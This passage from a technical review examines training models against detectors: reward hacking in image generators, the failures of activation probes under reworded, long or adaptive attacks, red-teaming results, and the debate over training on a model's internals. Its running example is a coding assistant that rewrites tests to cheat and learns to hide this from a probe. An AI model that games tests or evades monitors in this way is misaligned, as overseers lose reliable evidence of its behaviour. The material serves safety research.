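A third way is to keep the jump when computing the output, but use an invented slope when computing the gradient. In the example, the invented slope could be 10 for scores within 0.05 of the threshold and zero for all others. A quarter of the answers fall in that band, so the average slope is $0.25\times10=2.5$, the same as the slope of the alarm rate. The match is exact because the scores are evenly spread; with real scores it would be approximate.

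Machine-learning researchers routinely train through discrete steps. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, and in some versions a feature stays at zero until its input exceeds a hard threshold. Developers adjust those thresholds by gradient descent, using an artificial slope near each jump. If a detector contains such an autoencoder, the hard thresholds are weak evidence that an optimiser with full access can't follow a gradient through the detector.

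Smoothing can slow optimisation, however. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves that when gradient descent with a constant step size runs on a randomly smoothed function, the number of steps can grow strongly with dimension, even for simple convex functions. Too little smoothing also makes the slope estimate noisy, because few answers fall in the narrow band around the threshold, while too much can give the slope of a rather different detector.

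Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, give a small example in which the effect of a jump can be calculated exactly. A generator produces numbers from two equal clusters, one positive and one negative, and the reward subtracts a fixed amount $R$ from negative numbers. The generator works gradually, starting from noise, so a developer can steer it along the way. The authors compare three methods:

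- Following the reward's own gradient, estimated from any finite number of predicted outputs, has no effect. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so half the outputs stay negative.
- Averaging exactly over all the possible final outputs, and only then taking the slope, makes the chance of a positive number $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the steering. For $\lambda R=5$ that is 99.3%.
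- Running the generator $n$ times and keeping the output with the highest reward gives $1-2^{-n}$, or 99.9% for ten runs.

The same jump stops one optimiser completely but barely affects two others. Keeping the best of ten outputs doesn't require a slope, and it works here because half of all outputs are already good. It would work badly for an output with a starting probability of one in a million.

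### Replacing the discrete part

Another option is to replace the discrete component with a smooth one that behaves similarly. The usual software for JPEG compression, for example, isn't differentiable. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it so that gradients could pass through, then trained an image generator to make pictures that lose little in compression. The generator produced pictures with plain backgrounds and simple foregrounds.

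If nobody can write the function down, a developer can collect its outputs and train a differentiable network to predict them. Uehara and colleagues treat this as the standard first step for applying backpropagation to a reward from, say, a physical simulation, but they warn that collecting the data and building a suitable model can be difficult. Developers have long done the same in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train reward models to predict human judgement, which has no gradient. The trained network has errors of its own, and an optimiser may exploit those without finding a weakness in the original function.

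Some defences for image classifiers seem strong only because they hide useful gradients, which is called gradient masking. Many of these defences failed under later tests that did not depend on the hidden gradients. If a detector contains a jump, withstanding a gradient-based optimiser is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

### Image generators tuned to raise a fixed reward

The closest controlled comparison of optimisers with and without a reward's gradient comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, often 50, until a picture remains. Developers tune the model to produce pictures that score higher on some measure. A common choice is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained to rate images from 1 to 10. The predictor is fixed and differentiable, so researchers can give one optimiser its gradient and another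 only its value, and compare the results.

Clark and colleagues' DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) uses the gradient of the reward to train an image generator. It generates a picture, computes the reward, and backpropagates through the reward network and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This is possible because a picture is a list of continuous values, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the picture.

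ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), an earlier method, stops generation at a random step near the end, predicts the finished picture in a single step, scores the prediction and backpropagates through only that prediction step.

DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) uses only the reward's value. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced it, treats each denoising step as a decision. The model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a probability distribution that depends on the current one, $x_t$, and on the prompt $c$. The gradient, as *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes it, is

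$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right].$$

The estimator uses only the numerical value of the reward $r$ for the finished picture $x_0$. The same estimator transmits the indirect pressure on a detector, but here it is applied to denoising steps instead of words.

#### Speed

Clark and colleagues report that, on prompts that each named a common animal, their method maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. They point out that reinforcement learning discards useful information when the reward is differentiable.

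A path can be differentiable from end to end and still give a poor training signal, though. Clark and colleagues compared backpropagation through different numbers of denoising steps and found that performance fell when they went beyond the last ten. The gradients grew explosively along the longer path. Backpropagating through only the final step used computing power most efficiently, and it still changed how the model behaved throughout the denoising process.

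The methods improved the pictures at first but eventually collapsed to very similar high-scoring images.

#### Reward, prompt match and diversity

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured that damage more closely. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score, using three random seeds, and tracked how well the pictures matched their prompts and how varied they were. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but prompt match and diversity fell sharply. DDPO never reached a comparable score, and its diversity also collapsed quickly.

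DDPO scored lower partly because Kang and colleagues trained it for 500 steps and the other methods for 2,000, to match the running time of their own method. The experiment therefore shows that DDPO raises the reward more slowly, but not what reward it would have reached with more training. DDPO also lost diversity even at the modest scores it reached, which shouldn't have happened if the gradient were the cause of the collapse.

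Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, also follows the reward's gradient, but it backpropagates through only one denoising step, using a separate network to predict the finished picture. A KL penalty at every step discourages the model from moving away from the original generator. SQDF also gives less weight to early steps, where the prediction is unreliable, and reuses samples from earlier in training. At equal reward, its pictures generally matched their prompts better and were more diverse than those from DDPO or DRaFT, even when Kang and colleagues added KL penalties of several strengths to those two methods.

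In another test, Kang and colleagues treated the aesthetic score as a black box and allowed 15,360 evaluations. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used the scores directly. SEIKO and SQDF used them to train a differentiable copy of the reward, then backpropagated through the copy. "Bootstrap" and "UCB" are two ways of accounting for the copy's uncertainty.

| Method | Uses a gradient? | Aesthetic score | Prompt match | Diversity |
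| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a KL penalty | No | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Yes, of a learned copy | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Yes, of a learned copy | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Yes, of a learned copy | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

Higher is better in every column. For comparison, the untuned model scored 5.46 on aesthetics and 0.93 on prompt match in a related test. Hiding the gradient gave this reward little protection, because SEIKO and SQDF both beat PPO using a copy of the reward trained on a limited number of values.

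The prompt-match scores don't support the idea that optimising without a gradient preserves prompt match better. PPO scored better than SEIKO-Bootstrap, but its score varied so much between seeds (standard deviation 1.30) that the difference means very little. SEIKO-UCB did slightly better than PPO, and SQDF, which uses a gradient, did much better than all the others.

The methods in this comparison differ in several ways at once. PPO used the true reward, while the others used an imperfect copy. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.2 for PPO, 0.01 for SEIKO and 1 for SQDF, but the objectives differ enough that these weights are hard to compare. We therefore can't credit SQDF's result to any single part of the method. Still, the difference of 2.83 points in prompt match between two methods that both follow a gradient is much larger than the difference between PPO and either version of SEIKO.

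The damage from a gradient method also depends on the model. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, DRaFT raised the aesthetic score from 5.45 to 7.18, while prompt match stayed about level (0.88 before tuning and 0.91 after). Diversity still fell from 0.72 to 0.48.

Some of the damage may come from how crudely a method estimates the gradient. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a simplified case in which images are points in a Gaussian cloud and the reward is highest at a target point. At one steering strength, ideal steering would move the cloud's centre 67% of the way to the target and leave 33% of its variance. The usual shortcut, which estimates the gradient from one predicted output, overshoots the target by moving the centre 108% of the way, and squeezes the outputs together, leaving only 14% of the variance. This happens even though the reward is simple and has no flaw to exploit. Their analysis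 covers steering during generation, not training, so it is only a possible explanation for the collapse under DRaFT and ReFL.

#### Reward hacking without a gradient

Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward without its gradient. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards: a network that predicts human preferences, an object detector, a multimodal model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of the first two.

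Training mainly improved whatever the reward measured. The preference reward produced vivid, over-saturated pictures and made the objects less accurate. The object detector and the judge led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic quality. Combining the preference network with the object detector helped only partly. Under every reward, the model also produced duplicated limbs, distorted objects and blends such as a human body with a bear's head.

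To find the reason, Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such defects and one without. The preference network scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The object detector gave identical scores in 143 pairs and the judge in 149. Coarse scores didn't protect those two rewards from exploitation, because they didn't penalise the defects and so training didn't discourage them. A new reward built to recognise defects ranked 161 pairs correctly, and adding it to the others improved realism in every setup.

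Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's slope. Their experiments used no gradient method, so they don't test this hypothesis, but they do show that a wide range of rewards can fail without one.

### From image rewards to detectors

The speed advantage should apply wherever a gradient path exists. If a developer lets training backpropagate through a detector, the detector's score should move after far fewer evaluations, so a short training run that looks safe with a detached score is little evidence that a run with gradients would be safe. Detectors also have similar blind spots, since the probe missed the rare cheating answer much as these rewards failed to penalise some defects.

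But in these experiments the reward network is separate from the generator and reads only the finished picture, so tuning the generator can't change how the network scores a given picture. The reward is therefore comparable to a probe on a frozen copy, or to a judge that reads text. The image results don't measure what happens when a model can change the activations a probe reads, which is when a differentiable detector gives the optimiser an extra route.

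DRaFT's speed also depends on images being continuous, which lets the reward's gradient reach the generator's weights. Text sampled from a language model is discrete, so it blocks the gradient. A judge that reads sampled text is therefore closer to the DDPO case, even if the judge itself is a smooth network, and we can't use DRaFT's 200-fold advantage to estimate how useful the judge's gradient would be.

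The goals also differ. An aesthetic score can nearly always go a little higher, so an optimiser keeps raising it after the pictures have stopped improving. A penalty for unwanted behaviour leaves nothing more to gain once the detector stops flagging that behaviour, and a model can reach that point by behaving well. In a small example of this, Clark and colleagues trained a generator through an object detector to avoid pictures with people in them, using prompts for a farmers' market. Before training, most pictures had people in the background, and afterwards they contained only vegetables. The optimiser had the detector's full gradient and used it to remove the people rather than hide them from the detector. In another demonstration, they trained the generator towards a wrong label, and it learned to make animals that a classifier misidentified. The gradient was available in both cases, so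 its presence alone didn't determine whether training produced a real change or a fooled detector.

SQDF's good results need similarly careful interpretation. Its KL penalty limits how far the images can move from those of the original generator, and the reward network's only input is the images. A KL penalty on text gives comparable protection to a detector that reads text or a probe on a frozen copy of the model. It doesn't protect a probe on the live model in this way, because the penalty doesn't apply to activations.

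## Testing how robust an activation detector is

A probe on the live model can fail even if no one has trained against it. The mildest test runs the probe on the same request with different numerical settings. A harder test rewords the request or places it inside a long document, and the hardest has someone deliberately try to evade the detector. Published probes pass the numerical test almost perfectly but do worse as the tests get harder.

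### What a high AUROC leaves out

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC on new examples from the same sources as its training data, where nearly any detector does well. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in 15 open models from four developers. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples from the training sources, but a classifier based only on how often words and word pairs occur reached 0.96 to 0.98. A high score on this test therefore can't show whether a probe has learned anything deeper than vocabulary.

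AUROC also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while a detector in use has only one, usually set to give few false alarms. Suppose 6% of acceptable answers score above every unwanted answer, and the other 94% score below every unwanted answer. The AUROC is 0.94, but at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the detector catches none of the unwanted answers.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on a 7-billion-parameter agent using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to redirect an AI agent. The probe predicted whether the agent would follow the planted instruction with an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once.

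Part of the gap comes from how Gao counted false alarms. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the detector. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. False alarms accumulate in the same way when a monitor checks an agent at every step. Gao had also set a minimum of 40 cases in advance but had only 38, so the zero is a rough estimate. The gap was smaller but still wide on a different task, recognising high-stakes requests. A detector that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 on that task but caught only 64% of high-stakes requests at a 5% false-alarm rate.

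### The same text with different arithmetic

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, can change this order, and the number format determines how coarse the rounding is. A deployed probe therefore rarely receives exactly the activations it would have received in training for the same input.

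Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in batch size and number format affected 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or non-spam. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration and ran it under others, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats.

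When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed between configurations. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of that increase came from differences in the text, because rounding occasionally led the model to choose a different word and the two runs then continued differently. Where the words had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched.

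The model's own choice of words is a useful baseline for judging how stable the probes are. In bfloat16, the coarsest format, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of probe verdicts on the prompt, compared with 2.1% of the model's first words. The probes' AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, because the verdicts changed about equally in both directions and mostly for examples close to the threshold. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes' detection rate moved by at most 0.34 percentage points.

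Sentiment and spam are easier to recognise than misuse, and Khatri expects safety probes, which work at low false-alarm rates and with smaller margins, to be more sensitive to rounding. Still, rounding seems a minor worry for a probe that reads prompts. If a probe reads answers, an auditor who wants to reproduce an alarm should run it on the recorded text rather than generate the answer again.

### Reworded and longer requests

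Mishra and colleagues' main test used 2,248 requests whose wording suggests the wrong class. Of these, 1,712 were harmful requests written in slang, dialect or technical language, or presented with a persuasive justification or in a jailbreak-style wrapper. The other 536 were harmless requests, some in the same kind of wrapper and some with a word or two changed to make them sound violent or criminal.

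One of the detectors was Latent Guard, a published method that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Its original version learns these averages from 200 examples and reads the activations at the end of the user's instruction. On the reworded requests, its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the model, and the word-frequency classifier scored higher on all 15 models.

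To compare how much each detector caught, Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, a median of 4.5%. These are the medians for detectors trained on 2,000 examples per class, with all the probes reading the end of the instruction:

| Detector | Reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, retrained | Activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
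| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | Activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without this training | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | Text | n/a | 32.1% |

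The probes did about as well overall as classifiers using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, much smaller model computes to summarise a text. Access to the larger model's activations therefore helped little overall, but it did help with persuasive justifications, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the matching embedding classifier's.

Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply raised its catch rate to 44%, well above the model's own refusal rate. But there the score mostly follows the model's decision about whether to refuse. Much of the gain came from hedged or unusually worded refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching had counted as answers. In a sample of 135 responses to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. A detector that follows the model's decision can't be relied on for requests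 the model is fully willing to answer, which most need a monitor.

Long inputs can hurt a detector as much as changes in wording. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations about cyberattacks, and also tested them on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The averaging probe from the first section missed 99.1% of these attacks. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack makes up one nine-thousandth of the tokens being averaged. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest.

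| Attacks missed | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| In a long context | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Wrapped in known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The false-alarm rates behind these figures differ. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. From left to right, the false-alarm rates were 1.05%, 0.7% and 0.3% on ordinary short coding requests, and 11.4%, 6.7% and 14.1% on harmless security questions.

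The reworded and long requests that caused failures were all produced without computing gradients. The word-frequency classifier, which reads discrete words, also lost much of its accuracy on reworded requests. The averaging probe missed almost every long attack while the windowed probe caught nearly all of them, although both probes are differentiable.

### Deliberate pressure

Attackers look for whatever a detector misses, so its average performance on a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to how long it will keep working. Even the windowed probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model disguised. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

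Alfano and colleagues used an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan to find successful attacks on Beam, Reflection AI's language model, then replayed them to test their probe. They set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the response fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The tool had no feedback from the probe during its search, so the test measures how many existing attacks the probe stops. An attacker who could see what the probe flagged might find others that get past it.

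Anthropic's test came closer to real conditions, because people attacked the complete system. The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, and it didn't work on all eight questions. In production the system refused only 0.05% of requests.

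This result is good evidence that a system containing a probe can withstand serious attempts to break it, but not that the probe made the system stronger. An earlier version with two text classifiers and no probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The test also shows little about how the probe would perform alone. Wehner and Fritz review research on open models showing that deliberate pressure can make activation detectors miss what they were trained to catch.

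### Why laboratories use probes anyway

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already produced. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

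In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much detection is lost by making this saving. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and tested them on prompts disguised in new ways and on prompts from earlier red-teaming. The compute figures below are percentages of the main model's compute. The figures for the averaging probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential.

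| Detector | Added cost | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe using the peak of a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe reading an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | Similar to one costing 25% |

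Using a small detector to filter prompts for a large one saves most of the large detector's compute. If the filter uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total for harmless prompts is $0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.1\%$. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the filter and cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection on their test set.

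The comparison doesn't cover attacks aimed at these detectors, because the red-teamers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about the detectors or having access to them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse against attacks aimed at them, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked.

A probe that needs little arithmetic can still slow responses. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same four graphics processors as Beam, with 64 users at once, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

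### How Google and Anthropic train and combine detectors

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Choosing the best starting point typically reduced the weighted error by only 0.003, while switching from the averaging probe to the best design reduced the typical error from 0.064 to 0.025. They left long prompts out of the training data because including them made training 22 times as expensive, and the windowed design did nearly as well without them.

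Anthropic's probe scores an answer as the model writes it, which creates a problem with labels. The training label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Penalising the probe for a low score on those sentences would teach it to raise false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the probe's logits over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at each position $t$, and weight the training loss at that position by

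$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, as in the paper, a position with a logit of 3 has about 400 times the weight of one with a logit of −3. Scoring the harmless opening low therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. The averaging and the weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best.

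In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score. Google's cascade never averages the two scores, because the language model's output alone determines the result for cases that reach it.

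### Choosing the protection around a probe

Running a probe beside a text classifier has the best experimental support. It helps more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable requests, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either is enough, they miss 1% of attacks and the false-alarm rate roughly doubles to 0.2%. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate drops to almost zero but they miss 19% of attacks. A first-stage filter has the same weakness as requiring agreement, because both stages must flag an attack. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for the first stage, so the probe escalates over 100 times as much traffic as the system refuses.

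On about 7,000 exchanges from past red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Adding the probe to the classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second, more compute-intensive text classifier. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data that they used to compare the pairs, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination, though equal weights did nearly as well. The lower correlation on old attacks may not last once attackers search for prompts that get past both detectors. A designer should also check that the probe isn't just repeating the model's own decision to refuse, as Latent Guard did when applied just before the reply.

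Alfano and colleagues' detector has only about 350,000 parameters, so retraining it is quick. Retraining can also restore detection after the model itself has changed, as Wehner and Fritz found in most of their runs on one small model. But new data can't always make up for a weak design. Latent Guard's AUROC on the reworded requests rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 with 20 times as many examples.

A retrained probe also needs a new threshold, and setting one with a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent acceptable cases. Gao explains that the developer needs $(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05$ to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. A rate of 5% requires 59 cases, but 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's system refuses requests, requires 5,990.

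Keeping a detector secret makes it harder to target, but each refusal reveals something about what it detects. Flagging conversations for later review reveals less, though the user has the harmful answer by then. Secrecy is therefore most useful for a second detector whose verdicts users never see, backing up a first detector that can block answers immediately.

Query limits slow an attacker's search, even when the attacker sees only refusals. Alfano and colleagues' automated red-teaming system, tested against Beam with its defences fixed, achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each and 84% within 256. A cap of 30 queries per objective would have prevented many of those successes, but far from all, and someone with several accounts could get around it. A cap helps more when the system is harder to break. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took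 30 hours to find, which is long enough for a provider to notice the attempts and close the account.

Secrecy and query limits do not protect a detector if the developer puts its score into the training objective, because training then queries the detector on every sampled answer.

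## Deciding whether a detector may be used in training at all

If training uses a detector on every answer, the developer may end up with a model that passes the check and be unable to tell why. Some researchers conclude that nobody should train on a detector that reads a model's internals, even if no gradients pass through the detector. Others want experiments before they accept a ban, and expect the risk to vary widely with the setup.

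### The case for a ban

The best-known short version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 post *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives a rule for what to train on. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and the developer can examine M with a technique T, the developer should train only on X, because T is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving.

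For the coding assistant that rewrites tests, the argument runs as follows:

1. A probe flags most of the answers in which the assistant rewrites the test.
2. The developer subtracts the probe's score from the reward, so any change that lowers the score now pays.
3. The assistant can lower the score by leaving the tests alone, or by rewriting them in a way that the probe doesn't recognise.
4. The penalty is equally small in both cases, so it doesn't favour honesty over concealment.
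5. Any cheating that survives the training is cheating that the probe misses. A low score used to be evidence of honesty, and now it fits either case.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is a matter of degree, because in his argument Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much of the change will be honest and how much concealment. If concealment is rare, a low score is still good evidence.

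Yudkowsky has a further reason to worry about losing this kind of detector. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so watching that behaviour can't reveal what the AI is trying to hide. A developer would then depend on evidence from inside the model.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* restates the argument in terms of natural selection. Training for capability keeps creating bad behaviours, the penalty removes the ones the detector catches, and the rest accumulate. Suppose each round creates ten bad behaviours and the detector catches nine. After 20 rounds, the model has 20 bad behaviours that the detector misses. The detector still catches 90% of new ones, so an auditor who tested it on fresh examples would find nothing wrong. The post would allow such training only if developers ran their evaluations on the version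 from before the training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and kept the old one equally available.

### What an untouched test is worth

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) quantifies what a developer gives up. A model is aligned if it has the aims its developers intended. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

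Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and nine of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, nine also pass. A developer who discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time:

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5.$$

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and a small change in the weights is enough to make any failing model pass. All 100 models then pass but only 10 are aligned, so passing is no evidence of alignment. MacDermott puts the probability that a passing model is aligned at 10%, but notes that this figure depends on the path training takes and doesn't follow strictly from the setup.

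He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob announces the sentence and the prize on a poster round the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. They use the same test, but only Alice's result is good evidence of who speaks French.

A penalty can do damage even if most misaligned models still fail the test. If it lets through eight of the 81 misaligned models that would otherwise fail, the developer's chance of getting an aligned model falls from 50% to 35% (9 out of 26).

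But a penalty may also make some models aligned, which MacDermott's example leaves out. Suppose that $A$ aligned and $M$ misaligned models pass the test before anyone trains on it. Training then repairs $F$ of the failing models and teaches another $H$ to pass while still misaligned. The share of aligned models among those that pass goes up only if

$$\frac{F}{H}>\frac{A}{M}.$$

A developer risks more by training on a detector that works better as a final test. With MacDermott's numbers, $A$ and $M$ are both nine, so training has to repair more models than it conceals. If the test were right 99% of the time, $A/M$ would be 11, and training would have to repair more than 11 models for each one it concealed.

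The same formula covers an objection that MacDermott accepts. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is merely twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, holding the test back raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. Training on the test therefore loses little, and one repair for every 50 concealments would justify it. MacDermott suggests combining several independent detectors in such cases. Five independent tests of that quality would raise the probability to about 24%.

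A commenter on the post points out that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of them work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes now gets an aligned one only 35% of the time, because some misaligned model eventually passes even if no idea works. A developer should trust a model less if it passed after a long run of failures, since passing takes about four attempts on average if some ideas work and ten if none do.

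Real developers also use the results of earlier tests to choose what to try next, which is a mild form of training on the test. MacDermott acknowledges this, but notes that in ordinary machine learning, reusing a test this way does far less damage than training on it directly.

### Every training signal is a proxy

Developers already train models on human ratings, AI judges and software tests, all of which are imperfect proxies for what they want. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, sees no fundamental reason to allow training on such proxies for a model's behaviour but forbid it for its internals. He thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established yet. One potential benefit he sees is that internals may show more easily than text whether a model acted for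 the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

John Wentworth starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), he objects even to training on ratings of a model's output, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. The post favours training on some proxies, partly because developers trained current models on such ratings and those models seem helpful and honest in most contexts. This is modest evidence at best, since a model that had only learned what raters like would seem much the same.

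A commenter on Nanda's post gives a better reason to treat internals differently. Activations come before the written reasoning, which comes before the answer. A developer who trains on answers can still check the reasoning and the activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing earlier to check.

Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools. Training that defeats linear probes might not defeat nonlinear probes, probes for a different concept, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also says it may all turn out to be fragile.

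#### Hiding the behaviour or dropping it

Nanda also offers a way to predict whether a penalty will repair a model. Gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to reach. If the model can do well on its task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning to do that.

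Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for an undetected cheat, but disguising the cheat interferes with its programming and lowers its reward by 0.15, to 0.85. If an honest fix earns 0.9, training favours honesty even though the detector can be beaten. On a harder task, where an honest fix earns only 0.5, training with the same detector favours the disguised cheat. A test on easy problems could therefore make a detector look much safer to train on than it would be in real use.

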